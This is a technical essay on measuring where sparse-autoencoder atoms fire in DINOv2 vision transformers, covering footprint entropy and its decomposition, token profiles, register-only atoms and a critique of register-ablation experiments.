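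The border atoms also show that a "local" atom need not stand for a particular thing or part of a thing. Their maps all mark a relation between an object and its surroundings, which occurs wherever there is an object. The dictionary has at least 50 such atoms, and some may specialise in certain kinds of contour, but a single map can't show which ones do. In a photograph of one fox, a map that follows the ears looks the same whether the atom stands for fox ears or for outlines in general. Distinguishing the two requires maps of the same atom on images without a fox.

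## The footprint and its entropy

Fel and colleagues average each atom's maps across images, because thousands of maps are too many to compare by eye. They call this average the atom's footprint, and it has one number per token position. They studied the footprints of their DINOv2 dictionary over 1.4 million images.

The average shows whether an atom is more active at some positions than others. A single map can't show this, because an atom that fires at the left edge of one photograph may do so only because a dog is standing there. To sort 32,000 footprints, Fel and colleagues reduce each one to its entropy, which is low if the activity falls on a few positions and high if it is spread evenly. Entropy is easy to misread because it combines how much of each image the atom's activity covers with how much the location of that activity varies between images.

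### The computation

For a code matrix Z that covers N images, with t tokens per image and c atoms, the steps are:

1. Reshape Z from Nt × c to N × t × c. The numbers stay the same, but z(n, j, i) is now the coefficient of atom i on token j of image n.
2. Average over the images to get the footprint, ωᵢ(j) = (1/N) Σₙ z(n, j, i). For DINOv2-B, ωᵢ is a list of 261 numbers.
3. Divide the footprint by its sum, so that pᵢ(j) = ωᵢ(j) / Σₖ ωᵢ(k) and the values add up to 1.
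4. Compute the entropy Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢ(j) ln pᵢ(j), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.
5. Take exp(Hᵢ), the effective number of positions.

Fel and colleagues write out the reshaping and the averaging. They give no formula for the remaining steps, saying only that they use the entropy of the "empirical footprint distribution". The values must add up to 1 before their entropy can be computed, and the standard way to ensure this is to divide them by their sum. The natural logarithm is a convention, and base 2 would make every entropy value 1.44 times as large. The exponential converts the entropy in the same way as for a single map.

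Suppose a model has four tokens per image, and an atom has the coefficients (3, 3, 0, 0) on one image and (0, 0, 2, 0) on another. Its footprint is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0). Dividing by the sum, 4, gives p = (0.375, 0.375, 0.25, 0). The entropy is 1.08, and the effective number of positions is 2.95, just under three because the third position gets less activity than the first two.

Only a running total for each atom and position needs to be stored, which comes to 8.4 million numbers for 32,000 atoms. The full three-dimensional array for 1.4 million images would have about 12 trillion entries, nearly all of them zero.

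The entropy can't exceed ln t, which is ln 261 ≈ 5.56 for DINOv2-B. Lim and colleagues' version of CLIP has 197 tokens and a maximum of 5.28, so raw entropies from the two models aren't comparable. Dividing by the maximum mostly makes them comparable. For example, an atom that fires evenly on the left half of the patch grid has a normalized entropy of 0.87 in both models.

Other quantities in the literature have similar names. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), "firing entropy" measures how an atom's activity is divided among several models. A low value means that the atom fires for only one model, such as DINOv2.

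### Six invented atoms

The table gives the footprint entropy of six invented atoms in DINOv2-B. Each has the same strength wherever it fires.

| Where the atom fires | H | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 0 | 1 |
| All four registers | 1.39 | 4 |
| Bottom row of 16 patches | 2.77 | 16 |
| Left half of the grid, 128 patches | 4.85 | 128 |
| One patch, at a random place in each image | 5.55 | 256 |
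| Every patch of every image | 5.55 | 256 |

The last two atoms have the same entropy, although one activates on a single patch in each image and the other on the whole grid. Over many images, the single patch falls on every grid position equally often, so the atom's footprint is flat. Its entropy is therefore higher than that of the left-half atom, which covers 128 times as much of each image.

Fel and colleagues describe low-entropy atoms as "highly localized" and high-entropy ones as "spatially diffuse and positionally agnostic". The single-patch atom is positionally agnostic but not diffuse. "Localized" is accurate if it means that the atom fires at the same few positions across images, but readers can easily take it to mean that the atom covers a small area and wrongly conclude that a high-entropy atom covers a large one. "Position-specific" is a safer term for low footprint entropy.

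The entropies at the top of the table also barely distinguish between token types. An atom that fires evenly on all 256 patches and never on the other five tokens has an entropy of 5.55, while one that fires evenly on all 261 tokens has 5.56. Footprint entropy can therefore identify atoms that fire only on the class token or the registers, but not atoms that fire only on patches.

Entropy also ignores how the favoured positions are arranged. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) use the same averages, for models with a 14 × 14 grid, to calculate row and column selectivity. Row selectivity is the average activation in an atom's most active row divided by its average over the whole grid, and column selectivity works the same way. An even footprint scores 1, a footprint confined to one row scores 14, and they regard values above about 6 as concentrated.

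Selectivity is suited to finding atoms that mark narrow rows or columns, while entropy does not depend on the shape of the preferred region. On this grid, an atom that fires along one row and an atom that fires along the diagonal both have an entropy of ln 14 = 2.64. Row selectivity is 14 for the row and 1 for the diagonal, because every row contains exactly one diagonal patch. An atom that fires across the left half of the grid has a column selectivity of only 2, far below the level that counts as concentrated.

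### Splitting the entropy into two parts

Splitting the entropy into a part from within each image and a part from differences between images breaks the tie between the single-patch atom and the every-patch atom. Fel and colleagues' paper doesn't include this split, which follows directly from a standard identity in information theory.

Take one atom. Let Sₙ be the sum of its coefficients on image n, and let wₙ be Sₙ divided by the atom's total over all images. So wₙ is the share of the atom's activity that falls in image n. Let qₙ(j) be the share of image n's activity that falls on token j. The normalised footprint is then a weighted average of the normalised maps:

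p(j) = Σₙ wₙ qₙ(j).

For any image in which the atom fires on token j, −ln p(j) equals −ln qₙ(j) + ln[qₙ(j) / p(j)]. Averaging both sides over all of the atom's activity gives

H(p) = Σₙ wₙ H(qₙ) + Σₙ wₙ Σⱼ qₙ(j) ln[qₙ(j) / p(j)].

The left side is the footprint entropy. The sum Σₙ wₙ H(qₙ) is the average within-image entropy, with each image weighted by its total activation. The remaining sum is the mutual information between image and position. In short,

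footprint entropy = average within-image entropy + mutual information.

One way to understand the identity is to pick a unit of the atom's activity at random and guess which token position it came from. Footprint entropy is the uncertainty of that guess without knowing the image, and within-image entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the position.

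In the four-token example, the first image has two equally active positions and an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. The second has one active position and an entropy of 0. The first image holds 6 of the 8 units of activity, so its weight is 0.75 and the within-image average is 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.52. Adding the mutual information of 0.56 gives the footprint entropy of 1.08. If both images counted equally, the within-image average would be 0.35, and the two parts would no longer add up to the footprint entropy. Images in which the atom never fires have a weight of zero.

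The single-patch atom has a within-image entropy of 0 and a mutual information of 5.55, because the image completely determines the position. The every-patch atom has a within-image entropy of 5.55 and a mutual information of 0.

A third useful quantity, the gap between the footprint entropy and its maximum, measures how strongly the atom prefers certain positions overall. With it, the maximum of 5.56 in DINOv2-B divides into three parts for every atom, apart from rounding. The table assumes that the second, third and fourth atoms fire on all their positions in every image.

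| Atom | Positional preference (5.56 − H) | Mutual information | Within-image entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 5.56 | 0 | 0 |
| All four registers | 4.18 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Bottom row | 2.79 | 0 | 2.77 |
| Left half | 0.71 | 0 | 4.85 |
| One random patch | 0.02 | 5.55 | 0 |
| Every patch | 0.02 | 0 | 5.55 |

The mutual information and within-image entropy depend on this assumption. If the bottom-row atom fired on only one random patch of that row in each image, its footprint would be identical, but its mutual information would be 2.77 and its within-image entropy 0.

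Mutual information can't be negative, so the average within-image entropy never exceeds the footprint entropy. An atom with a footprint of 16 effective positions can't typically cover more than 16 positions in an image. Low footprint entropy therefore implies a small extent in each image as well as a fixed location. A small extent alone doesn't imply low footprint entropy, since a small atom that moves around between images has high footprint entropy.

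Exponentiating the entropies turns their sum into a product. Suppose an atom for dog heads has a within-image entropy equivalent to 12 patches and a footprint of 200 effective positions. The ratio is 200/12 ≈ 17, as if the head appeared in about 17 separate places across the dataset. An atom that filled the same 200 positions in every image would have the same footprint but a ratio of 1.

The split requires only two more running totals for each atom, one of Sₙ ln Sₙ over images and one of z ln z over individual coefficients. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the atom's total activation gives the average within-image entropy. Subtracting that average from the footprint entropy gives the mutual information. A program can collect all the totals in one pass over the images, without storing any maps.

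*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) uses nearly the same pair of quantities to compare attention heads. It adds two terms to DINOv2's training loss so that different heads attend to different regions of an image. To check the effect, it compares the average entropy of the individual heads' attention maps with the entropy of the average map, both on a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention.

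| Model | Average entropy per head | Entropy of the average map | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.884 | 0.927 | 0.042 |
| With the added terms | 0.749 | 0.917 | 0.167 |

Heads take the place of images here. Each head's attention adds up to 1, so all heads have equal weight and the gap is the mutual information between head and position on this scale, averaged over images. The gap is four times as large in the second model, whose heads are narrower and differ more in where they attend. Footprint entropy corresponds to the entropy of the average map, which is almost the same in both models and would not distinguish them on its own.

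### The distribution in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues found that footprint entropy varies continuously across the 32,000 atoms. Most atoms have high entropy, but a substantial minority form a tail at the low end. They also show the footprints of 2,500 atoms in order of entropy, ranging from activity on a few positions or one type of token to even activity. The tail contains atoms that fire only on the class token or the registers, and atoms for regions such as the left or the bottom of the image.

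The entropy values form a continuum, so any count of position-specific atoms depends on the chosen cut-off. An atom that fires on half the grid has an entropy of 4.85, out of a maximum of 5.56, so an atom can have a clear positional preference and still score fairly close to the maximum. A cut-off at half the maximum, 2.78, would classify the bottom-row atom as position-specific but not an atom that fires on two full rows, whose entropy is 3.47.

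The high-entropy majority is harder to interpret than the tail. Fel and colleagues report only the total entropy, not its two parts, so their distribution doesn't show whether these atoms are broad or small and mobile. The firing counts don't distinguish the two cases either. The average atom's roughly 91,000 firings could cover every patch of about 355 images, or a single patch, at varying positions, in each of 91,000 images, and both would give a nearly flat footprint.

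Other evidence suggests that many of the atoms with flat footprints cover only a small area in each image. Border atoms fire along narrow outlines, which can appear almost anywhere in the grid. Atoms for object parts should behave similarly. Elsewhere atoms, which fire outside an object when it is in the image, cover much larger areas and could also have flat footprints. The majority is therefore probably a mixture of small and large atoms, and the average within-image entropy would show the proportions.

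### Strength, firing rate and large tokens

A footprint combines how often an atom fires at a position with how strongly it fires there. If r(j) is the share of images in which the atom fires on token j, and s(j) is its average coefficient when it does, then

ω(j) = r(j) × s(j).

An atom's entropy depends on whether its strength varies between positions, not on its overall strength, since multiplying all its coefficients by 10 leaves p unchanged. Fel and colleagues found that rarely firing atoms tend to fire more strongly than common ones, but this difference between atoms has no direct effect on a single atom's entropy.

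Suppose an atom fires on each of 256 patches in 1% of images with a coefficient of 1, and on the class token in 10% of images with a coefficient of 25.6. The patches together contribute 256 × 0.01 = 2.56, and the class token contributes 0.1 × 25.6 = 2.56. Half the activity therefore falls on the class token, and the entropy is 3.47, or 32 effective positions. A footprint made from firing counts alone would make the atom look evenly spread instead of fairly position-specific, because the class token would get under 4% of the total and the entropy would be 5.50, or about 244 effective positions.

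The choice between weighting by activation strength and counting firings matters in DINOv2, because Fel and colleagues found that activation is higher on average on the registers and the class token than on patches. For atoms that fire on both kinds of token, weighting by strength could give a lower entropy than counting firings. Both versions take little compute, and a large difference between them identifies the atoms whose classification depends on the choice.

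Strength is unequal partly because some token vectors are longer than others. If every atom has length 1, the coefficients on a token must add up to at least the length of the reconstructed vector, so a much longer token needs larger coefficients. BatchTopK can amplify the effect by assigning more of the batch's active coefficients to tokens with high scores. Atoms restricted to the convex hull of the activations can vary in length, so the size of the effect then depends on how the researchers scale them.

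*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reduces this problem for the small DINOv2 models by training separate SAEs on register tokens and on unusually long patch tokens. Before training, it divides each set of tokens by its root-mean-square length. This puts the sets on a common scale, but the two dictionaries share no atoms, so no footprint can cover both kinds of token. With a single dictionary, a researcher could instead divide each coefficient by the typical token length at its position before averaging.

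Very large activations can also change which atoms the SAE learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few tokens have such extreme values that a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction exactly from many different combinations of atoms, and each training run finds a different one. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the extreme values occur mainly at the first position of the text, 62 such atoms fire almost exclusively there, and only 3% of them recur in other runs.

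By footprint entropy, those 62 atoms would be among the most position-specific in the dictionary, yet most of them are artifacts of the random seed. It isn't clear how far this applies to DINOv2, where the registers and the convex-hull constraint may both make the problem milder. But Delisle and Tan saw the same instability with BatchTopK, the rule the DINOv2 dictionary uses. Training with several seeds would show whether the number of low-entropy atoms is stable and whether the same atoms recur.

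### Centred objects, horizons and crops

The footprint reflects the typical layout of photographs. People usually put the subject near the middle of the frame, so an atom for dogs will fire more at the centre even if its response doesn't depend on position.

A moderate preference for the centre lowers footprint entropy only slightly. An atom that is twice as active in the central 8 × 8 patches as in the rest of the grid has an entropy of 5.49, compared with 5.55 for a flat footprint. If it is ten times as active there, its entropy is 4.95, still above the left-half atom's 4.85. Centred subjects alone are therefore unlikely to put many atoms at the far end of the tail, but they could account for some of the values in between.

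Horizons have a stronger effect. If the sky fills the top quarter of every landscape photograph, an atom for sky fires on 64 patches and has an entropy of 4.16, making it more position-specific by entropy than the left-half atom. Fel and colleagues suggest that their position-specific atoms may come from biases in the training data, leftover information from the position embeddings, or simple geometric features.

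Mannes and colleagues use a control that could help separate these explanations. After the network turns an image's patches into tokens, they shuffle the tokens' content but leave the position signals in place. Any spatial pattern that survives must come from position rather than the layout of photographs. If this test were applied to footprints, an atom that responds to the bottom row itself would still fire there, while an atom for grass texture would fire wherever the grass patches landed. The test is less informative for atoms that need a whole object. Shuffling breaks up a dog, for example, so a dog atom may not fire at all, in which case the test can't show why it favoured the centre in the original images.

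Cropping also changes the footprint. Centre crops keep subjects in the middle, whereas random crops scatter them over the grid and raise the entropy. Crops also enlarge the subject. In the DINOv2-style recipe of *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, the larger crops cover between 32% and 100% of the image's area before resizing. At 32%, an object that used to cover 12 patches can cover about 37. Random cropping can therefore increase within-image entropy, mutual information or both, so two sets of footprints are comparable only if their images were cropped the same way.

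That recipe also includes horizontal flips. If the dataset for a footprint contains every photograph and its mirror image, objects appear equally often on the left and the right, but any remaining left-right preference need not come from the model's position signals. An atom for the head of a dog that faces left will still fire more on the left, because such a dog's head is on the left in both original and mirrored photographs. Flips also leave the vertical layout unchanged, so the sky stays at the top. Fel and colleagues mention augmenting the ImageNet images used for their cluster centres. If the footprints come from similarly augmented images, they have already lost some of the photographs' typical layout.

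### Atoms that rarely fire

An atom that fires only a few times has a low footprint entropy regardless of where it tends to fire, because a few firings can't cover the grid. With M firings, the entropy is at most ln M, so ten firings give at most 2.30, which is lower than the bottom-row atom's 2.77.

The effect persists well beyond ten firings. Suppose an atom has no positional preference and fires on random patches with equal strength. The expected entropy is:

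| Number of firings | Expected entropy | Effective positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.36 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 5.41 | 224 |
| 10,000 | 5.53 | 253 |
| 91,000 | 5.54 | 256 |

After 100 firings, the atom looks more position-specific than one that actually fires only on the left half. At 91,000 firings, the average for the DINOv2 dictionary, the effect is negligible, but that average doesn't describe the rare atoms. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al.) found a long-tailed distribution of firing rates across atoms in a related dictionary on the same kind of model.

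Real atoms do worse than the table suggests. Active patches tend to be neighbours, so 1,000 firings may come from 50 images with 20 patches each, which is closer to 50 independent observations than to 1,000. Unequal activation strengths reduce the effective number of observations further, since one image with very large coefficients can dominate the footprint.

The split into two parts doesn't remove the problem. If an atom fires in only one image, its footprint is that image's map, so its mutual information is 0, the same as for an atom perfectly tied to a position. A better check is to shift each of the atom's maps by its own random offset, wrapping around the edges of the grid, and recompute the footprint. Repeating this many times gives the range of entropies to expect from an atom with the same maps and number of images but no positional preference. Only an entropy well below that range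 is evidence of a preference. A simpler test is to split the dataset in half, since a real preference should appear in both halves.

Comparisons between groups of atoms need similar care. When Mannes and colleagues removed their position-specific atoms, they compared the effect with that of removing random atoms with similar firing rates and activation sizes. Without this control, a difference between the groups could have come from how active the atoms were rather than where they fired.

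Some atoms never fire. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares dictionaries for DINOv2, CLIP and two language models, calls these "dead atoms". A dead atom's footprint is zero everywhere, so step 3 divides zero by zero and the entropy is undefined. Programs often add a tiny constant to every value to avoid this error. The dead atom then gets a perfectly even footprint and the maximum entropy of 5.56, so it is counted among the high-entropy majority. Researchers should therefore remove dead atoms before plotting the distribution.

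## Atoms that fire only on class or register tokens

An atom's token profile gives the shares of its activity on patches, on registers and on the class token. These three numbers come from adding up the 261 numbers in the atom's footprint by token type. Footprint entropy can't replace the profile because it doesn't distinguish between token types. An atom that fires only on the class token and one that fires only on the top-left patch both have an entropy of 0, but only the patch has a location in the image.

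### Computing a token profile

If p(j) is an atom's normalised footprint, its share on token type T is

π(T) = Σ p(j), summed over all tokens j of type T.

Raw shares of activity are misleading because patches far outnumber the other tokens. An atom with the same average activation on every token of DINOv2-B would still have 98.1% of its activity on patches. Dividing an atom's share on a token type by the share it would have if it activated equally on all tokens gives its over-representation on that type.

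| Token type | Tokens | Even share | Highest possible over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 256 | 98.1% | 1.02 |
| Register | 4 | 1.5% | 65 |
| Class | 1 | 0.4% | 261 |

Suppose an atom has 20% of its activity on registers and 80% on patches. Registers are only 4 of the 261 tokens, so they are over-represented by a factor of 0.20 / (4/261) ≈ 13. The average register gets 5% of the activity and the average patch gets 0.31%. For patches, this ratio can barely exceed 1 because they make up nearly all the tokens, so a patch-only atom is identified by a ratio of 0 on both class and register tokens.

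The even share is a fair baseline only if all token types are about equally active overall. In DINOv2-B, registers and the class token are more active than patches, so an atom's ratio for those tokens can exceed 1 without the atom being unusual. Another possible baseline is the token type's share of the whole dictionary's activity. If registers had 6% of that total, the atom in the example would be over-represented only 3.3 times.

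Calling an atom "register-only" or "class-only" requires a cut-off. Fel and colleagues count atoms by "token-type exclusivity" but don't state the cut-off they used. The strictest rule is that the atom never fires on any other type of token. Over 1.4 million images, a single activation on any of about 358 million patch tokens would then disqualify an atom from being register-only. A more lenient rule sets a minimum share of the atom's total activation that must fall on one token type. Suppose that in every image an atom fires on one register with a coefficient of 19 and on one patch with a coefficient of 1. Registers account for 95% of its activation, so a 95% cut-off would label it register-only, even though half its firings are on patches.

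Which tokens an atom fires on also depends on the sparsity rule. Under BatchTopK, an atom may have positive scores on many patches but never fire on any of them, because other scores in the batch are always higher. A larger k would keep some of the atom's patch scores, so a register-only atom could become a mixed one without any change in DINOv2.

### High-norm patches and the origin of registers

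Registers exist because large vision transformers repurpose some of their patch tokens. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues found that roughly 2% of the patch tokens in DINOv2 had a much larger norm (vector length) than the rest. These high-norm tokens, also called outlier tokens, appeared mostly in plain background areas. Linear classifiers predicted a patch's position less accurately from these tokens than from ordinary ones, but predicted the category of the whole image more accurately.

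Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was overwriting expendable patches with information about the whole image. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes this as recycling background tokens. Registers are tokens dedicated to the same purpose, and adding them largely removed the high-norm patches, made the feature maps smoother and improved results on tasks that need a prediction for every patch.

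A model without registers, such as the version of CLIP that Lim and colleagues studied, may store image-wide information in spare background patches. If it does, an atom for that information will fire on a few scattered squares of sky or wall. Its token profile will be 100% patches or close to it, and its activation map will look like that of a small background detector. A patch-only profile is therefore better evidence of local content in a model with registers than in one without.

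Later work has questioned both what causes high-norm tokens and how much the contents of registers matter. According to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace high-norm tokens to softmax, which makes each token's attention weights add up to 1. In their account, a few tokens end up with a disproportionate share of the attention.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the tasks it tested on DINO-family models needed plausible register values, but not the exact values for each image. Replacing registers with zeros does a lot of damage, but this doesn't prove that their content is essential, because registers are never all zeros in normal use. A register may still hold detailed information about an image that those tasks don't use.

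### The single class-only atom

In the 32,000-atom dictionary of DINOv2-B, Fel and colleagues found one atom that fires only on the class token. It fires there in every image, so its presence gives no information about what an image shows. They link the atom to the class token's position embedding and compare it to an ID or a passport. This is consistent with a separate experiment in which they trained linear classifiers at every layer to identify each token's position from its vector. Exact patch positions were recoverable up to layer 8 and then mostly lost, but the classifiers could still identify the class and register tokens at the last layer.

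The class token alone is nearly sufficient for classification, so the fact that only one atom fires exclusively on it does not mean it has almost no content of its own. DINOv2's official classifiers use the class token and the average of the patch tokens. *The Explainability Illusion* trained replacement classifiers that use only the class token, and their accuracy was within one percentage point of the official ones.

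The class token's content must therefore either be in atoms that also fire on other tokens or be missing from the dictionary. Much of it is surely in shared atoms, because ordinary patch tokens also hold information about the image's category. The same rabbit atom can help reconstruct both a patch and the class token, in which case it isn't class-only.

But there is also evidence that dictionaries miss some of the class token's content. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues trained a 16,000-atom dictionary on the same model and found that its reconstruction error was about the same on every token except the class token, where it was highest. This dictionary is smaller than the one with the single class-only atom, but both were trained with similar constraints on their atoms and with little weight on the class token in the loss.

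The convex-hull constraint may make the problem worse. If k-means distributed the larger dictionary's 128,000 cluster centres in proportion to token counts, only about 490 would represent class tokens, fewer than one for every two ImageNet categories. Atoms blended from so few centres would miss much of the variety among class tokens. The real number could be quite different, because k-means also places centres according to how spread out the vectors are.

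But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Registers have only four times as many rows as the class token, yet hundreds of atoms fire only on registers. At the same rate per row, 400 register-only atoms would imply about 100 class-only ones. The class token is probably more similar to patches than registers are. DINOv2's training sets targets for the outputs of the class token and patches but not for the registers, so their contents can be more distinct.

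Training a dictionary with more weight on class-token rows in the loss would show how much of the missing content can be recovered. Joseph and colleagues' class-token SAE for CLIP used nearly all its atoms at the last layer, which suggests that a lot of it could be.

### Hundreds of register-only atoms

Register-only atoms are harder to explain as mere labels. Four atoms would be enough to identify four registers, so Fel and colleagues argue that position can't account for hundreds of different atoms. But Delisle and Tan found that an SAE can split a single very strong direction among dozens of atoms, so a constant component of the registers could produce more than four labels. These labels should fire in nearly every image, while an atom for something in the picture should fire only in some. Sorting the register-only atoms by the share of images in which they fire would show how many are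 labels.

Fel and colleagues looked at the images that activate these atoms and found that they rarely correspond to objects, parts of objects or categories. Instead, they seem to respond to the following properties:

- lighting style
- motion blur
- caustics, the bright patterns that light forms after passing through water or glass
- effects of the lens, such as wide-angle warping or a shallow depth of field
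- artistic style or distortion

The examples are striking but selected. Fel and colleagues don't report how many of the hundreds of atoms fit this description, and anyone who searches that many for a theme will usually find some that match. Images that share one property also tend to share others. For example, photographs with motion blur often show cars, athletes or animals in flight, so an atom for fast-moving subjects could have much the same top images as an atom for blur.

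Editing images would distinguish these possibilities, and the same paper does this for atoms that matter in depth estimation. Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, including blurring them, sharpening soft edges and warping their geometry, and recorded how each atom's activation changed. To test a supposed motion-blur atom, one could add blur to sharp photographs of parked cars and sleeping dogs. The atom should activate on both if it detects blur, but stay inactive if it detects fast-moving subjects.

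### Does "only on registers" mean "global"?

An atom that fires only on registers may describe a small part of the image rather than the whole. Registers have no position in the image, but they collect their content through attention, which can draw on three patches as easily as on all 256. Such an atom could, for example, indicate that the picture contains a small bird.

An experiment with a different kind of register shows that tokens without a location can specialise in particular regions. In *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026) compress DINOv2-B's 256 patch tokens into 32 vectors, using a transformer that adds 32 register tokens to the patches and keeps only those registers at the end. The design does not assign any register to a part of the image.

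Calvo-González and Fleuret tested what each of the 32 vectors encoded by setting it to zero, reconstructing the patch tokens from the other 31, and measuring the change at each position, averaged over 10,000 images. Most vectors affected one compact area each, but one affected the whole image, mainly the background. In a version with only 16 vectors, most affected horizontal stripes instead.

Training requires the compressor's registers to reconstruct the patches, a task DINOv2's registers don't have, so DINOv2's may well be less regional. But an atom that fires only on one of the compressor's regional registers would have a token profile of 100% registers and still describe a specific part of the picture, such as the upper left.

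Even the properties on Fel and colleagues' list differ in how much of an image they cover. Artistic style and wide-angle warping usually affect the entire frame. Caustics may fill only the bottom of a swimming pool, and motion blur may affect a cyclist but not the street behind. To measure how much of the image a property covers, one has to change part of the image, for example by blurring only the left half, and see how the atom responds. A later section covers such causal tests.

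Patch tokens also contain global information, so it would be wrong to infer that only registers do. Calvo-González and Fleuret use an existing decoder that turns DINOv2-B's patch tokens back into images without the class token or the registers. The decoder's rFID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of reconstructed images are from those of the originals, is 0.62, where 0 would be a perfect match. A reconstruction that good must reproduce lighting and blur reasonably well, so the patches must contain information about both.

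The dictionary uses a register-only atom only on registers, but the same information can also be present on patches, either spread over several other atoms or in the part of the patch tokens that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The decoder was accurate on ImageNet photographs but got the colours wrong on synthetic images from a robotics task, which suggests that it partly fills in what photographs usually look like.

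### Separate dictionaries for registers and high-norm patches

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues selected tokens by type before training SAEs on them. They trained one SAE only on registers from DINOv2-small with registers, and another only on high-norm patches from DINOv2-small without registers. As controls, they trained two more SAEs, one on all the tokens of each model. All four used activations from layer 8 and had 2,048 atoms, which the paper calls features.

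Varma and colleagues defined high-norm patches as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms at that layer, or about six per image. The percentage comes from Darcet and colleagues, who saw these outliers emerge as models grew larger. A fixed percentage selects some patches even in a model with no real outliers, so in DINOv2-small the group may consist of patches whose norms are only somewhat above average. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* measures norms at a different point, the model's output before its final normalisation, which could select different patches.

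#### What the features stand for

Varma and colleagues report that register features cluster around high-level semantic concepts, while the features of high-norm patches mostly concern background and texture. They call the high-norm patches a "texture sink", where the model stores structural information so that it doesn't interfere with the content of other patches.

The labels come from captions. For each feature, the team found the nine patch tokens with the highest activations, cut out the corresponding squares of the images and asked Gemma 3, a model that processes both images and text, to describe them. It is unclear how this works for register features, because a register has no corresponding square. Taken literally, the procedure runs the register SAE on patch tokens, which it was not trained on. The captions then describe patches whose vectors resemble the feature. If many of those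 patches lie on objects, the feature will get an object label regardless of what makes it fire on registers. Captioning whole images in which the feature is strongly active on a register would avoid this problem.

High-norm patch tokens do correspond to squares of the image, but captions of those squares could also mislead. These tokens tend to lie in plain background areas, and according to Darcet and colleagues they have lost some of their local content. A caption of the square will mention background and texture because of where the token is, but it can't show whether the token still represents that texture or something about the whole image. The texture-sink hypothesis therefore conflicts less with the earlier account than it seems to.

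Varma and colleagues checked the labels by projecting DINOv2's activations into CLIP's representation space and comparing them with text there. The results agreed with the captions, which makes it less likely that Gemma 3's captioning tendencies produced the pattern. The comparison is still largely qualitative, and the paper lists a numerical score for texture against objects as future work.

#### What happens when features are removed

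The paper's most prominent result comes from ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. For each image, the team set the five most active features to zero, decoded the remaining code and put the output back into the model. They then compared the model's later representations with the originals by cosine similarity. They repeated the procedure with the five least active features.

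| SAE whose features were removed | Drop, top five | Drop, bottom five |
|---|---|---|
| Registers only | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches only | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the representation stable. The ratio appears smaller when the controls are taken into account. The control drop is 12 times as large in the model with registers as in the model without them, so the two models, or the interventions on them, differ even before token types are compared. Dividing each drop by its own control gives 6.1 for register features and 0.5 for high-norm features, a ratio of about 13. This estimate is also rough, because the control for the model with registers may itself disturb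 the registers.

Across the two columns, removing the five weakest register features causes almost as large a drop as removing the five strongest, so the drop can't depend much on what the features mean. Varma and colleagues accept this and look for a different mechanism.

The design of the SAE may explain the similarity more simply. The methods section describes a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, but the training results are for TopK SAEs with six active features per token. If the bottom five come from a token's six active features, they share four members with the top five, so the results are bound to be similar. If they come from all 2,048 features, they are already at zero, so removing them changes nothing. The 47% drop would then come almost entirely from replacing the registers with their SAE reconstructions.

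That replacement is itself a large disturbance, because the register SAE's reconstructions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 with the original registers even before any features are removed. A necessary control is to insert the complete reconstruction and measure the drop. If that drop were close to 47%, the five strongest features would account for only about one percentage point.

#### Removing whole registers

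Varma and colleagues also replaced entire registers with average values, cumulatively and one at a time. Replacing one register lowered similarity by only about 0.01. Replacing a second lowered it to about 0.50, and signals like those of high-norm patches reappeared in the attention maps. They infer that the four registers work as a shared buffer that can lose one register but not two.

The order of removal could produce the same pattern. If the similarity depends mostly on one register and that register is removed second, the similarity will fall at the second step even without a shared buffer. Replacing each of the four registers alone, and then each of the six pairs, would distinguish the two explanations. If there is a shared buffer, replacing any single register should not lower the similarity, but replacing any pair should.

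After the failure, the same five features were the most active in every image. Varma and colleagues call this set the Global Register Signature and take it as evidence that registers have a stabilising function independent of image content. But if the SAE received registers that had already been replaced with averages, its input was nearly the same for every image, which would be enough to make the same features the most active each time.

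The two studies' different measures may explain why the collapse seems to contradict *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, where plausible values were good enough. An average register should be plausible, but a shift that moves all images' representations in the same direction can greatly lower cosine similarity and still leave a task such as classification solvable. The way the average was taken also matters, because the average of one register over many images probably resembles that register, while a single average over all four registers may resemble none of them.

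### Two readings of what registers contain

The two SAE studies disagree about what registers represent. Varma and colleagues associate registers with high-level semantic concepts, while Fel and colleagues find that register-only atoms do not match semantic categories and instead describe scene-wide properties. The studies' set-ups differ in nearly every respect.

| | Varma and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
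|---|---|---|
| Model | DINOv2-small | DINOv2-B |
| Layer | 8 | Model output |
| Tokens in training | Registers only | All 261 |
| Atoms | 2,048 | 32,000 |
| Source of the labels | Captions of patches | Inspection of images |

The choice of training tokens could account for the disagreement on its own. Suppose a register encodes both that the image shows a rabbit and that it has motion blur. An SAE trained only on registers needs an atom for each, and both count as register features. An SAE trained on all tokens can use the same rabbit atom for the register and for the patches that show the rabbit, so only the blur atom is listed as register-only. Fel and colleagues' list would then consist of what registers contain and patches do not, at least not in the same form. Registers could therefore contain a lot of information about objects even though the list includes no object categories.

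One could test this explanation with the existing dictionary by encoding the registers, listing every atom that fires on them, and comparing the atoms that also fire on other tokens with those that fire only on registers. If the explanation is right, many of the shared atoms will represent objects and their parts.

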